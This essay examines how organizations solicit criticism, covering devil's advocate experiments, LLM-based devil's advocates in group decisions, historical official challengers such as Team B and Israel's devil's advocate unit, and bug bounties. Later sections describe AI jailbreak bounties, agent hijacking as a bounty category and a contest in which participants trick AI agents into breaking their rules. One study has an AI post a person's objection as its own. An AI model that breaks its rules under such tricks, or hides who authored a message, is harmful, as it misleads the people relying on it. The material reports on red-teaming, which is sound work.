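A sponsor can also invite everyone to criticize. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested this in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* with 52 groups of five women in Berkeley. Each group had 20 minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers gave some groups only the task. They gave others the usual brainstorming advice to produce many ideas, speak freely and never criticize. They told a third set to produce many ideas and speak freely, but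 also to debate and criticize each other's suggestions.

The groups that were free to criticize produced significantly more ideas than those that received only the task. They did not produce significantly more during the discussion than the groups that were banned from criticizing. The second comparison is fairer because both sets of groups heard the same encouragement to speak freely. The American results are therefore better evidence that criticism does not harm a group's output than that it helps.

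After the discussion, participants wrote down ideas they had thought of but not mentioned. People in the debate groups listed significantly more than people who had received only the task. An invitation to criticize may lead people to think of more than they say, although some may have run out of time or been waiting for a turn. A sponsor could collect some of these ideas by asking for private notes after a meeting. The study did not measure how fundamental the ideas were, so a proposal for another bus lane counted as much as one to rebuild the city without cars.

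### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can play devil's advocate without offending colleagues or losing a promotion, which are among the main risks for a human critic. But its audience has no good reason to think it believes what it argues. If dissent works because it is sincere, replacing a human advocate with a language model should help little.

For *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues recruited 350 people online, who worked in 120 groups of two or three. The groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. An AI system called RiskComp gave them a recommendation for each defendant. The researchers had deliberately trained it on skewed data, so it performed badly on Black defendants with relatively few earlier offenses.

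Most groups also had a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It challenged either the group's majority opinion or RiskComp's recommendation, and it either offered three short criticisms at the start or kept replying as the discussion went on. Of these four versions, only the interactive critic of RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardized scale (p = 0.047). With four versions compared against a control group, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in six, so the finding needs a replication.

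Attacking the majority's own opinion had no significant effect on accuracy. This fits the idea that people give up someone else's recommendation more easily than their own view, but only 17 groups faced the interactive version of that critic, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The interactive critic of RiskComp was the only version that improved accuracy, and its groups were the most accurate. But participants in those groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a sponsor who relied on such ratings would have dropped that version.

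Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The correct candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member had a different part of the information, and each part pointed to a different candidate. In 92 of the groups, a facilitator based on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, followed the conversation. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too quickly. Of these groups, 52 (56.5 percent) unanimously chose the correct candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without the facilitator (32.6 percent).

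The experiment did not separate the facilitator's three techniques, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate. Some of the improvement may also have come from greater agreement, even though the system was partly designed to disturb consensus. A group with two correct votes and one wrong vote counted as a failure, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not their choice was correct.

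Still, the facilitator worked without seeing the candidates' ratings, so it could detect that a group was agreeing too fast but not what the group had missed. When it sent its messages to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it. A critic with no special knowledge can realistically help in this way, but only if some member already has the objection in mind. Córdova and colleagues do not establish whether the method works when there is no decisive fact to find.

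In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a power imbalance, which neither experiment above had. They put 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice. The juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it, about promoting a team leader or hiring a contractor.

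In half the groups, a devil's advocate based on the model GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. The juniors in these groups rated the decision process 4.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.79 without AI. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell that some objections came from a person.

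The hidden channel made juniors feel less safe, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The juniors' average rating of their psychological safety was 3.17 when they could use the channel and 4.25 without AI, and their rating of the decision process fell to 2.92. Some said that the group had ignored their views once the AI presented them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In Nemeth's experiments, listeners discounted an opinion because someone had asked for it, even when they knew the speaker held it. In this study, the listeners had no way to know that a person held the opinion the AI presented.

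Across all conditions, the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 percent of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so this doesn't mean the seniors were wrong, but it does make the juniors' greater satisfaction with the AI's counterarguments poor evidence of influence. A critique program could likewise leave dissenters happier with the discussion without changing what the people in charge decide.

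### Why advocates beat silence but lose to sincere dissenters

An appointed devil's advocate can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one, which explains much of the apparent conflict between these findings. Schweiger and his colleagues compared advocates with groups that sought consensus, and Schwenk pooled comparisons with an unchallenged expert. Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared advocates with people who really disagreed.

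Managers in structured conflict groups re-evaluated their assumptions more, but participants in the personal injury experiment responded to an advocate by defending their first opinion. Differences in procedure probably explain part of this contradiction. In the 1986 version of devil's advocacy, the planners had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it, while Nemeth's participants could read the advocate's arguments, disagree and move on. The critics in the planning groups also wrote their own objections to a particular plan, whereas Nemeth's advocates had to follow a script to keep the arguments the same.

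The measures also differ, since judges in the planning experiments rated what a group wrote together, while Nemeth's team coded what individuals thought in private. In the same meeting, an advocate could force a team to write a better list of assumptions and also make each member surer that the original plan was right. The members might then return to their old view once nobody was checking.

Business Standard's *Book Extract* offers another explanation for weak advocates: they often don't challenge the dominant view hard because they have little to gain by it. This agrees with Che and Kartik's prediction about advisers who already share the decision maker's opinion. But it can't explain Nemeth's results, because her scripts gave the appointee and the sincere dissenter the same words, so the appointee's disadvantage came entirely from the listeners. In a real organization, an advocate may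 have both problems, making a weaker case to people less inclined to take it seriously.

A sponsor can look for people who already doubt the premise, let them make their own case, and require decision makers to answer them before a plan goes ahead. The planning experiments support requiring an answer, and the experiments on real disagreement support choosing people who already hold the doubt. None of these experiments tested the two measures together on an objection to an organization's existence.

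### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of the participants had almost nothing to lose. Chiang and colleagues paid each person a bonus of 40 cents for a correct group decision, and Córdova and colleagues offered $1.50. Lee and colleagues came closest to simulating a career risk by having seniors judge the junior, but in the end everyone received the same 20,000 won. An employee who tells a company to close its main business risks their salary and their colleagues' goodwill, and the executives who hear the proposal could lose their own jobs if they agreed to it.

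Nemeth's participants had also formed their opinions of the injury case only shortly before they met a dissenter, and no friendship or past decision depended on those opinions. By contrast, someone who has spent 15 years building a program has told donors, relatives and new recruits that it works. If people defend a new opinion about an imaginary lawsuit against a devil's advocate, they will probably defend such a program harder. The experiments may therefore overstate how well any kind of dissent works against a fundamental premise.

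Laboratory conditions could also make appointed advocates look worse than they are. A participant who gets the role on the day of the experiment has no time to learn the subject or earn a reputation for being right. The Church's devil's advocate and the official challengers in intelligence agencies held standing positions, so they had more time to do both, but their colleagues also had time to learn to ignore them.

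Nemeth's team also wrote the dissenting arguments in advance, so her experiments test how people respond to an objection, not whether an appointed critic would think of it. Critics in the planning experiments wrote their own objections, but about a company they knew only from a case study or a game. They had not absorbed the company's beliefs through years of working there, so those beliefs were easier for them to see and question.

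## Historical cases of official challengers

For about 350 years, the Catholic Church employed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood. In the twentieth century, American and Israeli intelligence each arranged for someone to challenge the agency's own beliefs about an enemy. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, these challengers worked on real decisions and attacked views on which colleagues had built careers.

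### The promoter of the faith

The Church's official was the promoter of the faith, and "devil's advocate" was a half-joking nickname. *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015) dates the first permanent appointment to 1631. Each candidate's case ran much like a trial, with one side presenting evidence of virtue and miracles, the promoter attacking it, and others judging. The promoter suggested natural explanations for alleged miracles and selfish motives for apparently heroic acts, according to Catholic Online's *Promotor Fidei*. Catholic Answers' *Devil's Advocate* adds that he had to write down every possible argument against the candidate, even slight ones.

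The rules gave the promoter of the faith considerable power. The candidate's advocate had to answer his objections in writing, and he could intervene at every stage, including the final hearing before the pope. Under the Church's 1917 code of law, local hearings were invalid if nobody had summoned a promoter. He could never praise a candidate or vote for one, so he could not win favor by agreeing.

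The Church therefore asked for objections in every case, made sure that someone submitted them, and required an answer. But every objection concerned one candidate. If the promoter won, the Church dropped that candidate and went on naming saints as before, so his objections were repairs. The premise objection came from Protestants. In *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, Barro and McCleary (2017) recount that Martin Luther and John Calvin denied that saints could intercede with God for anyone, which no promoter had the job of arguing. They also found that popes named more saints where Catholicism faced stronger competition from Protestantism, apparently to keep Catholics from converting.

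By the early 1980s, some Church officials found the promoter's objections repetitive and shallow. One official, Gumpel, wrote that they sometimes relied on irrelevant points and quotations taken out of context. Such objections are predictable when someone has to object to every candidate, including the good ones. The work also caused delays because one office had to study all the cases. In Martínez-Bordiú's *Meet the modern-day devil's advocate in the process of canonization*, a recent promoter compares the old process to "a very tight funnel".

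John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, kept the promoter but ended his duty to oppose candidates. The promoter would now chair the meeting of theologians who assess each candidate, and vote in it. Officials called relators took over preparing the cases, using historians' methods. Barro and McCleary write that the pope "eliminated" the devil's advocate, although the office remained. While the Church was drafting the reform, some officials regarded the promoter's new role as a promotion. Others objected that a neutral evaluator could not also be the opponent.

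Gray points out that nobody now has the specific duty to argue against a candidate, either at the theologians' meeting or at the later meeting of cardinals and bishops. If the experts all approve, the cardinals may hear no opposing argument. Medical experts can still reject a supposed miracle, and a candidate still needs the support of more than a simple majority of the theologians.

John Paul II canonized 482 people, compared with about 300 in the previous 600 years, according to the Pew Research Center. The increase had several causes besides the Church's reduced use of official objectors. About 400 of the 482 were martyrs, whom popes often canonize in large groups. Two groups, from Korea and Vietnam, account for 218 of them in the data from *Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022). Pope Francis's total of 942 is even more misleading, because 813 of those saints were the martyrs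 of Otranto, whom Ottoman soldiers killed in 1480, as *Pope Francis canonized 942 saints during his papacy* (Cummings, 2025) notes.

A better measure is the number of people other than martyrs who were beatified, the step before canonization. Popes beatified 0.7 of them per year before 1978, when John Paul II took office, and 12 per year under him. But the Church also cut the waiting period after a candidate's death from 50 years to 5, and the number of miracles needed at each step from two to one. The pope's enthusiasm mattered too. Barro and McCleary found that he beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes, after adjusting for the size of the Catholic population and other factors. They compared whole papacies, so their estimate includes his first five years, before the procedure was reformed.

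Ending the duty to oppose may have contributed to the increase, but these figures can't show how much. They also can't show whether the additional saints were less deserving, which matters because the office existed to keep out undeserving candidates.

### Team B

American intelligence agencies regularly estimated the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and aims. In 1975, a board of outside advisers to President Ford, believing that these estimates understated the threat, proposed that outsiders analyze the same secret data. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), members of the board took an active part in choosing three teams, known together as Team B. Two studied technical questions, and the third, under Professor Richard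 Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted.

In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the Pipes team said its members had been "deliberately selected" because they took a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. The team had at most twelve weeks to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied.

The team mainly criticized the CIA analysts' method. It said they relied too heavily on "hard" data, meaning information collected by technical means. Such data may show how many missiles a country has, but not what its leaders intend to do with them. The analysts inferred those intentions by assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans would in their place, an error the team called "mirror-imaging". Most American experts thought nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so the analysts interpreted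 Soviet missiles mainly as a way to deter an attack. The team concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted military superiority, and ultimately sought to dominate the world. It warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

This was a premise objection to the estimates, because many of their judgments depended on the belief that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to deter an attack. For the CIA as a whole, it was closer to a strategy objection, since the agency could have accepted it completely and continued to write estimates that were more pessimistic.

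The criticism of method was partly right. *Watching the Bear*, a later history published by the agency, acknowledges that analysts put nearly all their effort into Soviet capabilities and more often assumed Soviet intentions than discussed them. The Senate committee, which declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union, found the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet aims too short to be useful.

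The team's own conclusions held up much worse. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who wrote after the government had declassified most of the records that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong. It also quotes another critic, who mocks the team for describing the Soviet economy as large and expanding. Growth was in fact slowing, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The Soviet Union did not attack during the years of supposed greatest danger, but this is weak evidence against the team, which had called the peak only a possibility.

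Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the errors the team identified, such as judging each weapons program in isolation, still distort American assessments of adversaries. That could be true even if Garthoff is right, because a critic can correctly notice that an analyst has assumed an answer without evidence and then supply a worse one.

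The choice of team members made this more likely. The Senate committee concluded that it had "predetermined" the outcome, and recommended that future panels represent a wider range of views. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He said the armed services already took part in writing the estimates and could record their dissent. He added that the Pipes team had intimidated people with more balanced views rather than encouraging dissent.

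The Pipes team opposed the analysts, but its view was already shared by the board, which had pressed for the exercise and helped select the team's members. The economic case for paying advocates depends on having one for each side, but nobody appointed a fourth team to argue that the estimates exaggerated the threat.

The response also varied by team. According to the Senate committee, the two technical teams had a real exchange with the government's analysts and made a constructive contribution. There was little give-and-take on Soviet aims, partly because the agencies had sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. A draft reply in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), shows that intelligence officials took the critique seriously enough to check it against their estimates since 1960. But the committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned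 the official estimate around "180 degrees".

Team B may have had more influence outside the agencies. The committee could not establish who leaked details to the press during the exercise. Hart saw the leaks as part of a campaign to justify new weapons. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines whether the outside experts contributed to the military buildup of the 1980s. If they did, their objection to the analysts' premises may have changed national policy, even though it mostly failed to persuade the analysts and there is good reason to think it was wrong.

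### The Israeli devil's advocate unit

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel. Israelis still call this belief "the conception". Egypt and Syria attacked anyway. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the failure, recommended a unit to challenge prevailing assessments, and the army set one up, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is likely".

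By 2023, the unit had only a handful of staff. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked from Gaza on October 7, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a report by the Israeli television station Channel 12 summarized in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The Cipher Brief also describes two written assessments from that September, which argued that Hamas's outlook had changed and that it would soon attack, and reports that senior officials ignored both.

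These accounts differ on whether the unit's head wrote that Hamas could attack or that it would. They are also press accounts of internal documents, and after a disaster people have reasons to leak papers that make them look good or their rivals look bad. The academic article *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* states that Israel had no concrete warning of the attack. The article and the press accounts can both be right if the unit argued that Hamas was ready to fight but could not say when, where or how it would strike.

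The warnings were at the same level as Team B's criticism. They contradicted a belief underlying the assessments of Gaza, so they were premise objections to those assessments. For the army as a whole they were strategy objections, because the unit shared the goal of protecting Israel but disputed the army's understanding of the danger. The failure came after the sponsor had asked for such challenges and its appointed critic had submitted them to the right people.

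One explanation, suggested by the experiments, is that people discount an objection when they know the speaker's job is to raise it. But a sincere warning from someone without that job also failed. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, emailed senior intelligence officers that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, quotes this email and a lieutenant colonel's reaction to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant's rank may have counted against the warnings, but the unit's head had direct access to top leaders and failed as well.

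A third warning was much more general. In September 2023, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war, Israeli newspapers were full of discussion about whether such a failure could happen again. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote to the unit that it could, and asked for greater vigilance (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). This fits the view that organizations welcome sweeping criticism more easily than specific criticism. Everyone in an intelligence service can agree that it might be mistaken about something, whereas the sergeant was asking officers to believe that one particular plan was real.

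Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes an army investigation which found that officers had received both reassuring and alarming signs that night, and that several senior officers saw only part of the information.

Whether it was reasonable to set the unit's letters aside depends partly on how often it had raised similar alarms in quiet years. If, for example, an attack had followed one of 50 such warnings, a general could reasonably put the risk after the next warning at about 2 percent. Even a 2 percent risk of an attack like the one that followed, which killed about 1,200 people, might have justified sending more troops to the border. But a unit required to disagree will often be wrong, and its readers will learn to expect that.

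### The power to demand an answer

The head of the Israeli unit could write to anyone but apparently could not make anyone reply. The Church's old promoter of the faith could force a reply, because a candidate's case could not go forward until the advocate had dealt with his objections. He may have had this power because his scope was narrow. An institution can let an official hold up one candidate for years, since little depends on the date. But an army would be paralyzed if it had to refute every warning before carrying on, and the Church would never have completed a canonization if it had to refute Luther's objections to its doctrine first.

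Three famous cases can't establish how often official challengers succeed, since disasters attract more attention than quiet successes or false alarms. Two of the cases also come from intelligence work, where later events provide some test of what the critics said. A charity or company with a mistaken premise may never face a test that clear.

Team B alone is enough to disprove the claim that official programs elicit only objections that leave an organization's premises intact, although it took a board that already disagreed with the analysts to arrange it. The Israeli warnings show that even a correct objection that reaches the right people in time can fail to change what an organization does.

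## Records of bug bounties and suggestion schemes

Official challengers are rare, but bug bounties produce thousands of criticisms. Google alone paid 632 people from 68 countries for reporting flaws in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Records on this scale can show what outsiders submit in an ordinary year and what a sponsor does with it.

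### From report to payment

Wang and colleagues work at Google Research and had access to the company's internal records. In the process they describe, a participant submits a description of a flaw, and Google's security engineers triage it by judging the quality of the report, the severity of the flaw and the damage an attacker could do with it. If the engineers find a real problem, they send it to the team responsible for the product as a "product bug". One report can lead to several product bugs, but most reports lead to none. Engineers also merge bugs that have the same underlying cause.

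Reviewers then assign each bug a category, such as remote control of a machine, and a tier, from Tier 0 (systems whose failure would have global effects) down to Tier 3. Google publishes the maximum reward for each combination of category and tier. The reviewers set the actual amount, and can raise or cut it depending on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how good the report is. A bug without a tier often earns nothing.

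If someone used this process to argue that Google should not store people's location histories at all, an engineer might agree and still have no product team that could fix the problem and no tier to assign. The engineer could perhaps file the report as a feature request, but Wang and colleagues count only security vulnerabilities, so their data can't show how many such objections arrived or whether anyone at Google read them with interest.

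Rules on duplicates would also work against objections to a sponsor's fundamental premises. Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, and Google's 2023 rules for AI products exclude any issue the company already knows about. Without such rules, hunters could copy each other's findings and sponsors would pay repeatedly for the same repair. But the best-known objections to a company's existence are public, so a strict reviewer could reject them all as known issues. A second reporter also earns nothing, however long the sponsor has left the flaw unfixed. In January 2024, Google revised the duplicates policy for its Chrome bounty to separate actionable reports from non-actionable ones, according to its FAQ page.

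### What hunters choose to look for

Bounty hunters pay close attention to what a sponsor says it will accept. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters what affects their work, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Scope was the most important factor in choosing a program, ahead of the expected reward.

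The ratings come from a model that gives each factor a worth, π. The chance that a hunter ranks factor j above factor k is πj/(πj + πk). Scope had a worth of 0.156 and reward 0.120, so a hunter would rank scope above reward only about 57 percent of the time. The gaps were larger when hunters rated the benefits of the work. Money had a worth of 0.191 and learning 0.170, compared with 0.062 for altruism, meaning the wish to improve security for other people. A hunter would rank money above altruism about three times in four.

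Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to find bugs. Two also said that it let them examine a product as a whole, as a real attacker would. One wanted to know whether an adversary could reach customer data, and pointed out that adversaries "don't have scopes". A sponsor that divides its product into small permitted areas may therefore miss flaws in how those areas fit together.

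Two of the 24 bug hunters interviewed said they might not report a possible bug, to avoid an argument with the program's managers about whether it was in scope. This count isn't a rate, since nobody had time to comment on every topic, but a company's records don't show the flaws that hunters withhold. Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a manager's evaluation. Hunters can ask the platform that hosts a bounty to mediate, but it generally cannot overrule the sponsor's decision.

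Google's records show that bug hunters respond strongly when a sponsor changes its rewards. In July 2024, the company raised its maximum reward for a Tier 0 bug from $31,337 to $101,010 and left Tier 3 rewards unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the 6 months after it. The total number of bugs rose from about 37 a month to about 50. The number of Tier 0 bugs rose much faster, from about 6 in the entire earlier period to about 20 in the later one.

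The elasticity of the response, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment, was 0.2 for all bugs and 7.2 for Tier 0 bugs. The Tier 0 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4, because it is based on so few bugs. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may explain part of the increase. Still, experienced hunters found more Tier 0 bugs than before, and a small group of highly productive newcomers joined them.

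A sponsor can move skilled people toward harder problems by offering larger rewards. Google did this with problems that its engineers already knew how to recognize and grade. Tripling the reward for objections to the company's business model might bring in many essays, but reviewers would have no reward tier for them and would still find them hard to judge.

### Coding errors and design flaws

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's program paid 501 bounties totaling about $580,000, or roughly $1,160 each. Firefox's paid 190 totaling about $570,000, or $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28 percent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's. Both programs were economical compared with hiring full-time security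 researchers. Most recipients received only one bounty.

These are good results for a repair program. But the share of patched flaws doesn't measure how much harm the bounties prevented, because a report is worth most when an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first.

The same study also contains a criticism of Firefox's design. Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to a difference in architecture. At the time, Chrome, unlike Firefox, ran web pages in restricted processes, so that an error in handling a page was less likely to give an attacker control of the whole computer. Removing this difference meant rebuilding the way Firefox ran web pages, not just fixing its flaws one at a time, so the criticism was closer to a strategy objection than to a request for an ordinary repair.

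That argument came from three academics, not from a bounty hunter. They compared the records of two rival companies, which was possible because both companies published their security advisories. A sponsor that looks only at its own reports, one at a time, could miss the same conclusion for years. The comparison still rested on the assumptions that people should have web browsers and that these two organizations should make them.

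It is harder to say how often a single report identifies a design flaw. Wang and colleagues sort bugs by tier, severity and the merit of the report, but not by whether the cause was a programmer's mistake or a decision about the product. Some bounty programs accept reports of both. OpenAI's program, for example, covers "design and implementation issues" that could lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. An AI agent that can send a user's email without asking for confirmation might qualify. Its code could work exactly as the designers intended, and the problem would be fixed by adding a confirmation step.

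### The scopes of AI companies' bounties

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible issues, if they include clear recommendations for fixing or limiting the problem. OpenAI also asks for a remedy when a flaw falls outside the listed categories. Those categories include the hijacking of agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account suspensions. For an agent's harmful actions that are not on the list, the report must indicate "plausible and material harm".

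OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Google's 2023 rules similarly exclude using an AI product to do something potentially harmful that other tools already make possible. Both exclusions keep the companies from paying for trivial findings, but they also rest on the assumption that a company is responsible only for the harm its product adds to what people could already do. Some critics of AI dispute this assumption, arguing that making a harmful task easier for millions of people matters even if a determined person could always have done it. Critics cannot usefully make this argument in a bounty report, because the reviewer has to apply the assumption to decide whether the report is valid.

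In October 2025, Google opened a dedicated bounty program for AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excluded jailbreaks and alignment issues, which concern models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Google said that a bounty was the wrong format for problems with a model's content, and that the program was meant to bring security and abuse reports directly to the company and reward them promptly. It asked people to report content problems through a feature in each product and to include the model, the context and other technical details.

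This is a reasonable position. A chatbot may give one strange answer and never repeat it. Engineers usually need many examples to change a model's general behavior, and may have to retrain it, so it is hard to say what a single example is worth or when the company has fixed the problem. Many reports from ordinary users could be more useful than a few from hunters competing for a prize.

The rules of Google's new program still affect which criticism earns money. The program paid up to $20,000 for attacks that altered a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and bug hunters had already earned more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Evidence about alignment bears more directly on whether a company should build AI models, since a company that cannot make them behave as intended has a weaker case for building them. Under these rules, people who submit such evidence cannot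 expect a bounty.

Jailbreaks can earn a reward when a sponsor defines the target narrowly enough. OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a standing private program in July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement. They then try to defeat a set of safety tests that OpenAI defined in advance. From the end of that month, the program covered only one model, GPT-5.6. The nondisclosure agreement has an obvious justification, because a published jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. But it might also prevent a participant who concluded that no safeguard of this type would ever hold from publishing the evidence.

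Some companies pay for attacks on their own systems through an outside organizer. In October 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who could trick AI agents into breaking their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. A contest that covers several companies allows comparisons between them, which a single company's bounty does not. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually defeat every company's models within about a day.

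Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the companies have since made their models much harder to defeat. He has an interest in saying so, because these companies are customers. If he is right, the pattern across companies was real, but it would have been wrong, or at least too early, to conclude from those results in 2024 that guardrails on AI models could not work at all. That conclusion would have been a serious objection to releasing the models.

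The people who enter have changed too. The best performer in the original contest was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for tricking chatbots. Testing agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people now have both the ability and the desire to do it. Gray Swan has added training for beginners. If the work still becomes a specialty, a larger share of the critics will have careers that depend on companies continuing to build models and pay people to test them.

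The largest rewards go to conventional security work. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum payment for an exceptional critical flaw to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 23 times the maximum in its Safety Bug Bounty. The gap gives a bug hunter with both security and safety skills a strong reason to work on security. It doesn't show that OpenAI considers safety less important, because it may partly reflect what criminals would pay for a serious security flaw.

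### Is a missing premise objection a failure?

A defender of bounties can reply that they exist to find faults that can be repaired, and that the Chrome and Firefox bounties succeeded at this. A hospital phone line for reporting broken equipment is not flawed because no caller uses it to question surgery. Narrow rules also help the hunters. Akgul and colleagues found that unclear scope was one of their main frustrations, and a program that accepted every sort of objection would be hard to describe clearly.

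There is also little sign that bounties draw people away from deeper criticism. Bounty hunters who work mainly for money and to learn new techniques would usually otherwise pursue another bounty or work a regular job.

The defense fails if a sponsor uses a bounty to show that it is open to criticism in general. Suppose a company faces calls to stop releasing a product, and its spokesperson replies that it has paid outsiders $2 million to find fault with it. The payments may be real and useful, but the bounty's rules did not allow payment for arguing that the company should stop releasing the product. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) notes that companies often commission audits of their AI systems defensively, after people have criticized the harm those systems do. A company could also use a bounty defensively.

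OpenAI's announcements make fairly modest claims about its bounty programs. The company describes its safety bounty as a way to identify abuse and safety risks in its products, not as a debate about whether to sell them. The page for the biology bounty invites applicants to "help us make frontier AI safer". This wording assumes that someone will make frontier AI, but the page doesn't claim that the program tests that assumption.

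### Bounties for social harm

Sponsors can extend bug bounties beyond security. In a conference talk, Camille François described how Facebook and Google have paid for reports of data abuse, and how Twitter and the video game company Rockstar Games have extended bounties to biased algorithms. Kenway, François and colleagues studied such programs for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms* (2022), they asked when bounties could help people find, expose and stop this kind of harm, and observed that hardly anyone had examined the question.

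A wider scope lets in criticism that ordinary security programs would reject, but it does not by itself direct that criticism at an organization's premises. For example, if a program covers software that guesses people's gender from photographs, one participant might show that it makes more mistakes with transgender people and suggest better training data. Another might say that software should not guess anyone's gender, which is a premise objection for the firm that sells it. A bounty that ranked entries by the size of the error they revealed would reward the first participant but have no way to score the second.

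People harmed by a system may be more likely than security specialists to raise the second objection. *Bound by the Bounty* examines bias bounties as a way to involve affected communities, in this case queer people, in identifying and assessing the harm that AI does. It criticizes other audits for rarely drawing on these communities' knowledge or examining the balance of power between them and the auditors. Inviting different critics may therefore elicit more objections to premises than accepting more kinds of flaws would. But a company that alone decides what counts as harm can still treat every objection as a request for better accuracy.

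One recommendation from Kenway and colleagues would reduce that control. According to Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, they recommended protecting adversarial research by outsiders and guaranteeing some form of public disclosure. Publication lets other people draw general conclusions that no single hunter is paid for, as the three academics did with Chrome and Firefox.

Testing a company's product without permission can lead to a lawsuit, so many bounties include a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow the rules. Of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 considered bounties without a safe harbor risky, and six said they would not take part in them. Because the promise depends on following the rules, a researcher investigating a harm that the sponsor has excluded may have no protection. Stronger legal protection for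 outside research would let people study such harms without first persuading the company to add them to the bounty's scope.

### When reports pile up

Widening the scope also increases the number of reports, and AI has made reports much easier to write. In July 2026, the software platform GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reported that technology companies were receiving so many poorly researched reports that they had trouble finding the real flaws among them.

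A large number of reports can severely hurt an unusual argument's chances. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each of 10 reports, but only six minutes on each of 400. Six minutes may be enough to test a supposed attack, but it is not enough to follow a long argument that the company has misunderstood its own customers. A tired reviewer may reject that argument based on its first paragraph.

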